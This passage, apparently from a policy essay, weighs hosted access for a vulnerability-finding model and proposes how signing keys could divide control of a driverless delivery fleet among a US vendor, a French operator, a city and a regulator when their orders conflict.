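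The case for hosted access depends on what the model can do. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to keep it where the developer can monitor and withdraw it. However, restricting one model achieves little if others can do the same. This objection was strong in the Fable 5 case, because in Anthropic's own tests every model it tried could produce the exploit code from Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7, whose developer, Moonshot AI, usually publishes its models' weights. The objection does not apply to a dangerous ability that only a hosted model has. A hospital has much to gain from disconnecting a model that only reads scans, and such a model presents little risk of this kind to the public.

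### When vendor, operator and state disagree

Suppose the example fleet belongs to a French operator, runs driving software from a US vendor and works in a French city. The US government orders the vendor to disable the software for foreign users. The operator tells the vehicles to finish their deliveries, and the city tells them to clear a road for ambulances.

The vehicles will follow instructions from whichever centre's signature their software accepts. If only the vendor's key can sign new rules, the vendor's shutdown takes effect even if French law forbids it. A French court could fine the vendor later, but the stopped vehicles would already be blocking the ambulances.

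Many systems apply the strictest rule, so that an action needs the consent of every centre. This works well for simple bans, such as keeping out of a street, but it gives each centre a veto over the whole service. If each of three centres wrongly blocks the vehicles 0.1% of the time, and never at the same moment, the fleet loses about 26 hours of service a year. The method fails when two centres require opposite actions, such as "stop now" and "clear the road", because neither is a stricter version of the other. It also fails if the vendor requires vehicles to send telemetry to the United States for safety monitoring and the state requires that data to stay in the EU.

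A better design gives each centre a key that authorises only certain kinds of command. The city could close roads, the operator could assign jobs, and the vendor could disable a faulty route planner. Shutting down the whole fleet could require signatures from both the vendor and the operator. The operator could then block a shutdown ordered by a foreign government, but it could also block a justified recall to protect its revenue. The French regulator would therefore need a key that could replace the operator's signature in an emergency.

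A vendor with separate keys still faces a legal conflict. Under level 2 of the proposed Act, a provider under foreign control would have to show that its owners can't make it enforce foreign sanctions, unless those sanctions are legitimate under EU or national law. A US parent company can't promise to ignore its own government. It could set up a European subsidiary with its own staff, signing keys and copy of the source code, so that the parent had no technical means to shut the service down. But a US court might still order the parent to use its rights as owner, for example by replacing the subsidiary's directors. This is a good reason to include ownership as well as technology in the level 3 criteria, even if ownership is an imprecise test.

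If the parent obeyed the US order, the EU subsidiary could face fines, and customers could claim compensation under the proposal. If the parent refused, it could face penalties in the US. Companies in this position will probably obey the state that can hurt them most, as Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with.

A vehicle that was offline during the dispute may receive both the vendor's shutdown command and the city's order when it reconnects. If it obeyed the latest message, the outcome would depend on network delays. The operator has to agree with the vendor and the city beforehand which centre prevails on which subject, and store those priorities on the vehicle.
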